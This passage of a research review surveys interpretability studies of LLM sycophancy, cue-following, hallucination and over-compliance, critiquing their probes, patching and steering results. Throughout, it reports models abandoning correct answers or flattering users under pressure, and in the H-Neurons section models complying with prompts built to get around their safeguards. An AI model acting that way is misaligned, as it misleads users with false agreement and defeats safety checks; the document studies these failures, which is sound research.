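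The early heads also do more than copy a letter. Of the ten with the largest effect in Llama, eight were also in the top ten for trivia questions without options. Eight were also in the top ten when the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed another, and eight when the user only described the wrong option, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element".

### When the user only expresses doubt

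The overlap fell to four heads out of ten when the user disagreed without proposing an alternative and asked, "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. The evidence is indirect because it combines a patching result, showing that the heads contribute to the change of answer, with a probe result, showing what they encode. This is still the best candidate for a real override, because the model has already given the correct answer and the heads that help change its answer encode the correct one.

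Gupta and colleagues tested the same behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2b by preventing six layers from attending to the user's challenge and a fixed reply that followed it. The share of correct answers that the models withdrew fell from 37% to 0% in Llama and from 36% to 1% in Gemma. Doing the same in six random layers changed nothing. They also patched the heads they had linked to following a user's suggestion. This reversed 75% of the withdrawals in Gemma but 44% in Llama, below the 50% they had set in advance as a pass. The Llama result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that doubt and a stated opinion use partly different heads in that model.

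### Pressure from several speakers

A model may also read other models' opinions, for instance when several models debate an answer. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it could answer with a probability above 0.8. They added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, written to be either persuasive or weak. The arguments appeared in the user's message, as Llama's own earlier turns, or as a tool result. The table shows how often Llama switched to the wrong answer.

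| Where the arguments appeared | Persuasive arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Llama's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 93.0% |
| Result of a tool call | 98.0% | 99.75% |

A user who forcefully asserted the wrong answer, with no other speakers, succeeded 44% of the time. Agreement among the speakers had a larger effect than their names or the number of arguments. Three persuasive but anonymous arguments succeeded 35.75% of the time, and adding a closing line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%. One dissenter undid most of the effect. When one of the three speakers argued for the correct answer, the rate fell to 5.25% in the user's message, 24.5% in Llama's own turns and 44.25% in the tool result. A dissenter who asserted the correct answer without arguing for it had 80% to 90% as much effect.

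Not all of this is giving way to a user. Trusting a tool is often right, and a model that repeats what seems to be its own earlier answer is being consistent. The internal results still resemble those for a single user's opinion. Kumarappan and Mujoo copied the residual stream from a run without the arguments into a run with them, which had no effect at layers 10 to 12. Copying raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.289 at layer 14 and by 0.668 at layer 16, out of a total gap of 0.764. From layer 18 onwards, it closed 96.8% of the gap.

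Early patches fail because later layers can still get information from the arguments. Patches from layer 18 onwards work because the model has by then extracted the information it will use. In the same Llama model, Chen and colleagues found that a single opinion begins to have an effect at about layer 12 and that the answer is retrieved from layer 17. Attention carried the effect of the arguments too, and patching the feedforward networks made no detectable difference.

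Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained probes to read the correct answer from Llama's activations in runs without the arguments, then tested these probes on runs with the arguments. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. At the last layer, the probes scored 18.75% when the arguments were in the user's message and 1.5% when they were in Llama's own turns. The activations along the probes' directions indicated the wrong answer. A new probe trained on the runs with the arguments might still find the correct answer along other directions, so this result doesn't show that the activations no longer encode it.

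They conclude that pressure suppresses features involved in sound reasoning rather than activating a special circuit for sycophancy. To test this, they took the 100 sparse features that pressure had changed most and reset them to their average values without pressure. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened reduced that probability by 15.6 points, while resetting only those it had strengthened had almost no effect. But the full reset raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points, and the rest of the lost probability went to the other two wrong options. If the features carried the reasoning that leads to the correct answer, restoring them should have raised its probability more.

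### Different kinds of sycophancy

These experiments concern agreement with false claims, but people also call a model sycophantic when it flatters them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise and from genuine agreement. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each and could steer each behaviour independently, according to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Stopping a model from flattering users may therefore leave it just as likely to agree with their false claims.

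Baez and colleagues divided agreement itself into two types. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it first takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's view as its own. For each type they collected 500 conversations in which the model gave way and 500 in which it did not, and recorded the activations at the end of the model's last reply. Probes trained on one type and tested on both gave these AUROC scores:

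| Model | Trained on factual, tested on factual | Trained on factual, tested on opinion | Trained on opinion, tested on opinion | Trained on opinion, tested on factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. The difference-in-means directions for the two types of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering results were similar. In Gemma, steering with either direction could change either type by 63 to 82 percentage points.

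In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by only 11. The factual direction was much less selective, changing factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19. Baez and colleagues present their method as a test for double dissociation, but the steering results show at most one of the two selective effects that a double dissociation requires, because the factual direction affects both behaviours almost equally.

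They also steered Llama with the two directions at separate strengths, which reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%. A single combined direction reduced them to 11% and 14%. Using two strengths should give some advantage because the search has more settings to choose from. Another limitation is that they read the activations after the model had written its reply. A probe at that point can detect an apology or an endorsement in the text, which is an effect of giving in to the user and need not resemble the cause.

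In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose that sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it has three modes, driven by warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. They report that the modes produce such similar text that a classifier could identify them with only 57.8% accuracy, but that probes on the model's activations separated them perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer examined.

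The way Jain and colleagues produced the modes makes the second result much less surprising. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a doctor praising a patient who has private doubts about the treatment. For each mode, a fixed system prompt told Gemma to play a certain kind of person. The approval-seeking prompt describes "a socially savvy, energetic, and highly adaptable person". They then read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before Gemma wrote anything. Every example of a mode contained the same description, so a probe only had to detect which of a few fixed texts Gemma had just read. They subtracted the activations for a neutral persona in the same situation, which removes the effect of the situation but not that of the description.

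The comparison with the text is also uneven. The 57.8% comes from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies without training on labelled examples and chose among five personas, including a neutral one and one that resists pressure, so guessing would give 20%. The probes were trained on labelled activations and did not have to identify the fifth persona.

To address this problem, Jain and colleagues wrote situations meant to bring out each mode without a persona, and probes identified the mode with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. These situations must differ in content to create different kinds of pressure, so wording could explain this result too. Transferring probes between the personas and the situations gives better evidence. The transferred probes were 81.7% accurate at layer 22 after a constant difference between the two settings was removed. The two settings therefore have something in common,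 though it may be the topic of conflict or flattery rather than a way of giving in.

Their interventions gave little evidence that the modes have separate mechanisms. Adding eight directions for a mode to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing a mode's directions had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The modes mostly used the same attention heads, and no head was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Another limitation is that Gemma was playing a character who gives in to other people in a story, which may work differently from giving in to its own user.

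### Other cues that change an answer

A user's opinion is one of many irrelevant details that can change a model's answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such cues in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides a suggested answer, the cues included an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, an unsound argument for it, worked examples with wrong labels and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. OLMo-2-7B followed the fake earlier answer about 99% of the time.

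For each cue, they took the questions that a model answered correctly without it. They then computed a direction as the difference between the mean last-token activations when the model followed the cue and when it resisted. These directions predicted which answers would change on datasets not used to compute them, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. Subtracting a direction restored 7% to 20% of the lost answers at strengths that preserved at least 90% of the correct ones, while a random direction restored under 5%. The directions therefore have some causal influence, but most of the errors remained.

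The overlap between the directions depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for four of the cues had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another, but in Llama-3.1-8B the same four were no closer than any others. The directions for a suggested answer and a fake earlier answer were partly opposed in Llama (cosine −0.25), although both cues give the model a supposed answer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the biases are distinct.

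Their steering results suggest more overlap than the cosines do. In Llama, subtracting a cue's own direction at a higher strength restored 29.2% of the answers. Subtracting another cue's direction restored 21.9%, and subtracting a random one restored 0.8%. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found still more overlap among attention heads. Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of the eight most influential heads with the outputs those heads produce when the cue is absent. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across four kinds of cue in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whereas doing the same to eight random heads reversed at most 8%. When they left one cue out while choosing the heads, the replacement still reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that cue had changed.

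The refusal results had the same pattern. Different types of refusal had different directions but largely shared a mechanism. The same heads could pass on several cues, each of which changes the activations in its own way. Multiple-choice tests may partly explain this sharing, because every cue has to lead to a letter as the answer. The heads played only a modest role when models answered in their own words.

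Uncertainty only partly explains why models follow cues. A model's lead for the correct answer over the next best option, measured without the cue, predicts which answers will change with an AUROC of only 0.69. Gupta and colleagues also steered models to be more confident in 13 settings, with no consistent effect on how often they followed cues. Letting the model reason first reduced cue-following more when it could work out the answer. Tulu-3-8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, followed wrong cues on 84% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and 10% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 92% to 64%.

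### What alignment training changes

Many researchers blame sycophancy on alignment training, in part because human raters can prefer replies that agree with them. The July study by Gupta and colleagues seemed to support this. In all of the five families except Qwen, the base model changed only 0.2% to 4% as many answers as the aligned model. Base activations also contained little information about which cues the aligned model would follow. Across successive versions of OLMo-2-7B, the share of known answers that changed rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example replies.

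Kumarappan and Mujoo found nearly the opposite. They compared base and aligned models on questions that both could answer, across four model families and three kinds of pressure. The base model gave in at least as often as the aligned model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In Qwen, alignment reduced how often the model gave in from 92.0% to 37.9% when the arguments appeared as the model's own turns.

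The October study may explain the conflict. In July, Gupta and colleagues had prompted base models in the chat format, which these models had not learned to use. The team now reports that four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format and so had few correct answers to abandon. When the team gave both the base and aligned versions plain text, alignment significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six families. In OLMo-2, cue-following rose from 33% to 43% after alignment, but this increase was no longer significant when the team scored the written answers.

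Base models also seem to have the relevant heads already. Copying some of these heads' weights from a base model into its aligned version barely changed how often the aligned version followed cues, so the difference between the two models probably lies elsewhere. Chat training adds the ability to use the heads in a conversation. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant replies with no cues in them, and in chat format it then followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads found in the aligned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Sycophancy in chat can therefore appear without any training that rewards agreement.

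Later training can still make sycophancy worse. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 go through preference optimisation and then a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program has verified as correct. In 12 of 13 comparisons across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after the final stage than before it. Raters' preference for agreement can't be the direct cause of this increase, because the final stage rewards correct answers.

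To find what had changed, Gupta and colleagues ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and measured

share moved = change caused by the swap / difference between the versions.

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 0.30 in the earlier version and 0.40 in the later one. If the swap raises the earlier version's figure to 0.37, it has moved 0.07 of the 0.10 difference, a share of 0.7. The actual shares for suggested answers were 0.61 to 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In Tulu, the first round of controls failed a test that had been set in advance, because swapping some random sets of layers moved just as large a share. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains an attention head that is important for following cues. New random sets without that layer moved a share of less than 0.3, but Gupta and colleagues designed this control after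 seeing the first results.

A successful repair must stop models from following wrong cues without making them ignore correct ones. Reducing attention to the cue does not do this. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting that attention to a tenth of its normal level removed 75% of the errors caused by a wrong suggestion, but also 76% of the improvement in accuracy from a correct one. Ablating Chen and colleagues' early heads might have the same drawback, since they measured its effect only with wrong opinions or none. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar problem with training, and cites evidence that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at changing their answers when a user gives a good reason.

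## Neurons, heads and directions shared by several failures

The four failures may have separate causes, as Sun, Lu and colleagues argue. Several of them may instead share a cause, such as a general tendency to give users whatever they seem to want. A model might name the maker of a medicine that doesn't exist, abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it, and explain how to build a weapon. Each time, it goes along with the user instead of declining, disagreeing or refusing. If one internal tendency produces all three failures, a single repair could reduce them together, and a repair meant for one would also change the others.

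Social bias fits this hypothesis less well. When a model recommends a man over an equally qualified woman, the user usually hasn't asked it to. Most studies of shared causes also leave bias out.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

The most direct evidence for a shared cause comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They put trivia questions to six open chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining. They then measured how much each neuron in the feedforward networks contributed at each token:

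contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the network's total output.

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 contributes 0.02. Gao and colleagues averaged these contributions over the tokens that state the answer, such as a person's name, and separately over the rest of the reply. They then trained a linear classifier, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and Gemma-3-4B has about 35 among its 348,160 neurons.

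On new trivia questions, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They were also more accurate than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions. The results were less consistent for questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy was above 95% in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, but only 43.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50.6% for random neurons and 50% for guessing. In Mistral-7B, the random-neuron classifier was already 80.9% accurate, so high accuracy on that test was easy to achieve.

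The right and wrong answers come from different questions, so it is hard to say what the neurons detect. When a model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, it usually doesn't know the answer, and these questions probably involve more obscure people and places. The neurons could therefore respond to obscurity or uncertainty.

### Amplifying the neurons

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. The models then faced four kinds of test:

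- questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- multiple-choice questions accompanied by a text containing fabricated claims
- questions that the model had answered correctly, followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- 390 questions that a model should refuse to answer, each combined with a prompt designed to get around its safeguards

On all four tests, models generally went along with the prompt more often as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy requests even when the result is false or unsafe. On this view, a model hallucinates because it tends to give an answer when the user expects one.

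This result counts against the idea that H-Neurons only detect unfamiliar subjects. If they did, amplifying them should have made the models more cautious rather than less, because strengthening the unknown-name direction in Gemma 2 2B made it decline more questions.

The effect seems modest, though. Compliance rose with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, tripling the neurons' activity raised compliance by only about 5 or 6 points. The rise was also uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy increased at first and then fell, perhaps because strong amplification pushed the activations outside their normal range.

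Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection, but they describe no such comparison for scaling. Amplifying any small set of neurons might make a model less careful, so without that control it is hard to attribute the effect to H-Neurons in particular.

The four tests also differ in what counts as a failure. A user who supplies a text often wants an answer based on it, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training, so following the text isn't always a failure. In the sycophancy test, the user only doubts the model's answer and doesn't propose another. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses partly different attention heads when a user expresses doubt and when a user states an opinion, so H-Neurons might affect the model's response to one and not the other. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that patching the same model's feedforward networks, where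 H-Neurons are located, did not detectably change the effect of persuasive arguments.

The neurons appear to predate chat training. When Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the chat models to the corresponding base models, the classifiers still predicted wrong answers better than chance. Chat training also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of the average neuron. Base models also seem to contain the attention heads that later pass on a user's suggestion in sycophantic answers.

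### Repeating the search for H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked in these models too. A classifier for Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia with only nine neurons and 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight, but only 0.628 on Natural Questions, the set of real search queries.

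The choice of neurons was much less reliable. In three searches on Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. This is a known weakness of the penalty, because when two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and small details of the data can determine which one it keeps. Finding a neuron this way therefore doesn't show that the model depends on it more than on the neurons correlated with it.

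Cavus and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection on new training sets drawn at random from the same data. On average, two selections shared 45% to 69% of their combined neurons, depending on the dataset. They also tried a different penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of choosing among them. At most a quarter of the original neurons were among the top-ranked neurons under this penalty.

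No neuron was selected for all three datasets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but the biomedical and search-query sets shared none. Even so, the trivia classifier reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. The simplest explanation is that many neurons carry overlapping information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and each search picks a few of them.

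Cavus and colleagues then silenced or doubled the selected neurons. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model and questions | Normal | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The paper interprets the 2.4-point drop in Gemma's accuracy as support for the claim that these neurons control behaviour. But if the neurons caused hallucinations, silencing them should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it, and doubling their activity should have the opposite effect. In both models, accuracy fell with either intervention. This looks more like the effect of disturbing neurons that help to produce ordinary answers. Intervening on random neurons in Gemma also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, only about 1 point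 less than intervening on the selected neurons. The significance test compared silencing the selected neurons with normal operation, not with intervening on random neurons.

Two explanations would reconcile the drop with the original claim. One is that the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and silencing the neurons makes it decline ten questions, three that it would have got right and seven that it would have got wrong. Its accuracy falls from 50% to 47%, but its false answers also fall, from 50 to 43. Reporting refusals separately would show whether this happened.

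The two studies also silenced different kinds of neurons. Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with positive weights, which are more active in wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a nonzero weight, so their sets may contain some that are more active in right answers. Gao and colleagues also chose the penalty strength partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the selected neurons silenced, which favours sets that do little damage when silenced. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty.

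The results from Cavus and colleagues weaken the claim that a few specific neurons are the source of hallucination, but not the claim about over-compliance, because they did not retest false premises, misleading texts, pushback or harmful requests. They also did not test the models' general abilities after silencing the neurons, which they regard as the most important next step.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and judgements of truth

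Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads shared by two tasks in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other task, the model is asked whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this "factual lying", although the model only judges a statement.

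For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output differed between the right and wrong versions. Pandey then compared the top heads from each ranking, setting their number to the square root of the model's total so that two unrelated rankings would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 were the same for both tasks. Across the twelve models, the shared portion ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In seven of the models, the heads for sycophancy also overlapped with those for a third task, in which the prompt told the model to lie.

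Pandey also tested individual connections by path patching, which copies a head's output to only one of the later components that take it as input. In Gemma-2-2B, the connections that mattered most for sycophancy also mattered most for judging statements, with a correlation of 0.993 between the two sets of effects. The results were similar in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

Both tasks compare something false with something true, so heads that respond to falsehood would rank highly in both, even if they had nothing to do with giving way to a user. Chen and colleagues raise a different objection to earlier work on sycophancy heads, including Pandey's. They say this work rarely separates heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that output the answer, so the heads it identifies could be doing either.

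One of Pandey's controls suggests that the shared heads respond to whether something is true. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with a different factual task that still required the model to judge correctness, 13 of Gemma's 15 heads remained the same. When the replacement didn't require that judgement, only five did.

Setting the shared heads' output to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with users who were wrong from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore seem to help Gemma disagree with users who are wrong. The stable accuracy suggests that Gemma has other ways to judge a statement when no user is involved, or that other components take over.

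In Qwen3-8B, the same procedure had the opposite effect. Qwen had agreed with every wrong user in the test set, and zeroing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy in judging statements stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the unchanged score doesn't show that the intervention preserved any ability to judge them. Neither the claim that the shared heads cause sycophancy nor the claim that they prevent it easily explains both results.

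The effect of individual heads is also harder to detect in larger models. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, but removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points, and by 27 points in the later Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey suggests that large models have backup pathways that do the same work as these heads.

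### Whether the model notices the error

Pandey draws the stronger conclusion from these results that models notice the user's mistake and agree anyway. The averages used to compute the sycophancy directions include every prompt in which the user is wrong, whether or not the model gave in. Llama-3.3-70B gave in only 3.5% of the time, so its average mostly reflects prompts where it resisted and provides little evidence about what happens when it gives in.

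The results from Qwen3-8B are better evidence because the model agreed with every user who was wrong. A probe trained to tell whether the user was wrong also distinguished false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Qwen's activations therefore seem to have contained information about the error while it was agreeing. As with other probe results, this doesn't show that Qwen could use the information in its answer.

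Pandey also compared cases in which a model rejected an error with cases in which it agreed, measuring the preference for agreement or disagreement at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups reached 20.1 at layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the last layer. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct judgement. But a large gap in the middle layers would also appear if Gemma had detected the error only in the cases where it disagreed. Evidence of an override would require the sycophantic cases themselves to favour the correct answer before switching. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap had no peak in the middle layers.

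Further training can change how often a model gives in without changing much of this shared structure. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also trained two models to disagree with wrong users, which reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The probes still transferred from sycophancy to true-or-false statements about as well as before.

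These results make sense if the heads help judge whether a claim is true and something else determines what the model does with that judgement. In that case, sycophancy and false statements both use that judgement, but different faults could turn a correct judgement into a wrong answer in each case.

### Directions for personality traits

A personality trait may be another shared cause. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. As *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes their results, these traits include sycophancy, and the vectors can be used to monitor a trait and to change how strongly a model expresses it.

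*Playing Devil's Advocate* tested directions for general roles, not designed with sycophancy in mind. In two models, adding the directions for critical roles reduced sycophancy, up to a certain strength. A direction can therefore change a failure without being specific to it. A model playing a critic will disagree more often, but this doesn't mean its ordinary sycophancy comes from too little of a critic's character.

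*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes that sycophancy is a mixture of several traits. In Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion and little like those for openness or conscientiousness. The only evidence is cosine similarities, and a sycophancy direction computed from cheerful, agreeable text could resemble extraversion because of the text's tone.

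If failures share directions, steering against one should affect others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured such side effects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering refusal consistently also changed social behaviours, even with the methods that best balanced the intended effect against side effects. The trade-offs for social bias varied most.

For hallucination, the side effects depended on how the experimenters had computed the steering direction. They steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, which roughly means inventing unsupported facts, with directions computed in two ways. One also reduced intrinsic hallucination, in which a model contradicts the text it has been given, while the other made it worse. A side effect can therefore come from the particular direction used as well as from a cause that the failures share.

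Steering only when a certain condition holds often reduced the side effects while keeping most of the intended effect, so some of the overlap comes from applying a vector to prompts that don't need it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering agreement also had little effect on praise, and vice versa, in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and other models. If both came from a general tendency to please users, steering one should have changed the other more.

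### Behaviour that persists across turns

Several behaviours may also seem related because a model tends to repeat whatever it has just done. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using conversations in which each question resembled the one before. They studied hallucination, refusal and sycophancy separately and measured

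persistence = chance of repeating the behaviour + chance of continuing without it.

If a model refuses 70% of requests regardless of whether it refused or complied in the previous turn, its persistence is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying, so their persistence was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57.

Simhi and colleagues also averaged the activations at the first token of answers with the behaviour, did the same for answers without it, and measured the angle between the two averages. The table gives the range of results for each behaviour. Its last column comes from a separate test in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept the question the same and varied the previous turn.

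| Behaviour | Persistence with similar questions, average of three models | Angle between average activations | Persistence with the same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57–1.59 | 34°–67° | 1.05–1.17 |
| Sycophancy | 1.14–1.33 | 15°–28° | 1.13–1.20 |
| Hallucination | 1.12–1.13 | 6°–14° | 1.03 |

Persistence and angle had a correlation of 0.78 across models and datasets. Simhi and colleagues describe the model as geometrically trapped by its history, because a wide angle means it has further to move to change its behaviour. However, the results for the three behaviours form separate clusters. Refusal scores highly on both measures, and this alone could produce much of the correlation.

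The similarity of neighbouring questions is a bigger problem. A model may refuse two requests in a row because both ask for help with the same crime, even if the first refusal has no influence on the second. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were on unrelated topics, the angles stayed about the same but most of the persistence disappeared. With the question held fixed, the previous turn still had some influence, but refusal no longer stood out from sycophancy. Much of refusal's high persistence therefore probably came from the requests themselves.

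The study also measures correct refusals, not refusal failures, and in half of its sycophancy data the user gives the right answer. All three behaviours could persist because models imitate earlier turns of a conversation, which would be a shared influence but not a shared disposition to comply. A better test for a common cause would check whether one failure makes a different one more likely, for example whether a model that has just invented a fact is more likely to agree with a wrong user. Simhi and colleagues leave such interactions for future work.

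### How a shared part can coexist with distinct signatures

Even if each failure has its own signature, meaning a characteristic difference in activations, several failures can still share components. Suppose the activations for two failures differ from those for successful answers by

hallucination = (3, 4, 0)

sycophancy = (3, 0, 4),

where the first number is a shared tendency to comply and the other two are specific to each failure. The cosine similarity between the signatures is (3 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.36, which is fairly low, and a probe could separate them perfectly using the last two numbers. Yet reducing the first number would weaken both signatures, and an experimenter who did so might see both failures become rarer. Reducing the second number would affect only hallucination.

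Low similarity between two signatures is therefore weak evidence against a shared cause. Even if one intervention changes both failures, each may still have causes of its own.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence vector changed independence by 1.29 standard deviations, but persistence itself by only 0.52. The vectors still had different secondary effects. The autonomy vector raised the share of the model's tool calls that ran code from 0% to 48%, whereas with the tool-use vector, 88% of the calls were web searches. The experiment did not test any of the four failures, but it shows that separately trained vectors can have mostly the same effect.

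Two behaviors can also share components without sharing a direction. Pandey tested agreement with users' opinions on questions that have no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the heads that ranked highly for factual sycophancy also ranked highly for agreement with opinions, but the opinion direction was almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. The same heads can thus pass on different information, as they seem to do for different misleading cues. Zeroing the shared heads had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. Agreement fell by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, while the token scores in Gemma-2-2B shifted slightly towards agreeing.

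The table compares the main interventions on neurons and heads by what they changed.

| Intervention | Model | Factual answers | Sycophancy | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying H-Neurons (Gao and colleagues) | Six models, 4B to 70B | More false premises and misleading texts accepted | More correct answers abandoned after doubt | More compliance |
| Silencing selected neurons (Cavus and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
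| Zeroing shared heads (Pandey) | Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy from 69% to 70% | From 28% to 81% | Not tested |
| Zeroing shared heads (Pandey) | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy stayed at 50% | From 100% to 39% | Not tested |
| Ablating early opinion heads (Chen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy barely changed | Mostly removed | Not tested |

Only the first intervention moved several failures in the same direction, so the case for a general tendency to comply depends heavily on it. The interventions on attention heads changed sycophancy but barely affected factual accuracy, which suggests that at least part of sycophancy has a separate mechanism.

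Both could be true if H-Neurons make a model more likely to comply and separate heads determine whose answer it adopts. Silencing H-Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B should then reduce both harmful compliance and sycophancy more than silencing random neurons in the same layers does. Ablating the early opinion heads should reduce only sycophancy.

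## Whether a direction that steers a behaviour also produces it

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse, the model may also use that direction when it refuses without steering. Or the added vector may make later layers produce a refusal through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never activate. In that case, monitoring the direction could miss real refusal failures, and a repair based on it could fail to fix their cause.

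Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the changes that prompts produce. They tested a Qwen model on putting words into the past tense and a Llama model on translating from English to Spanish. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's worked examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then steered the model back towards the right answer.

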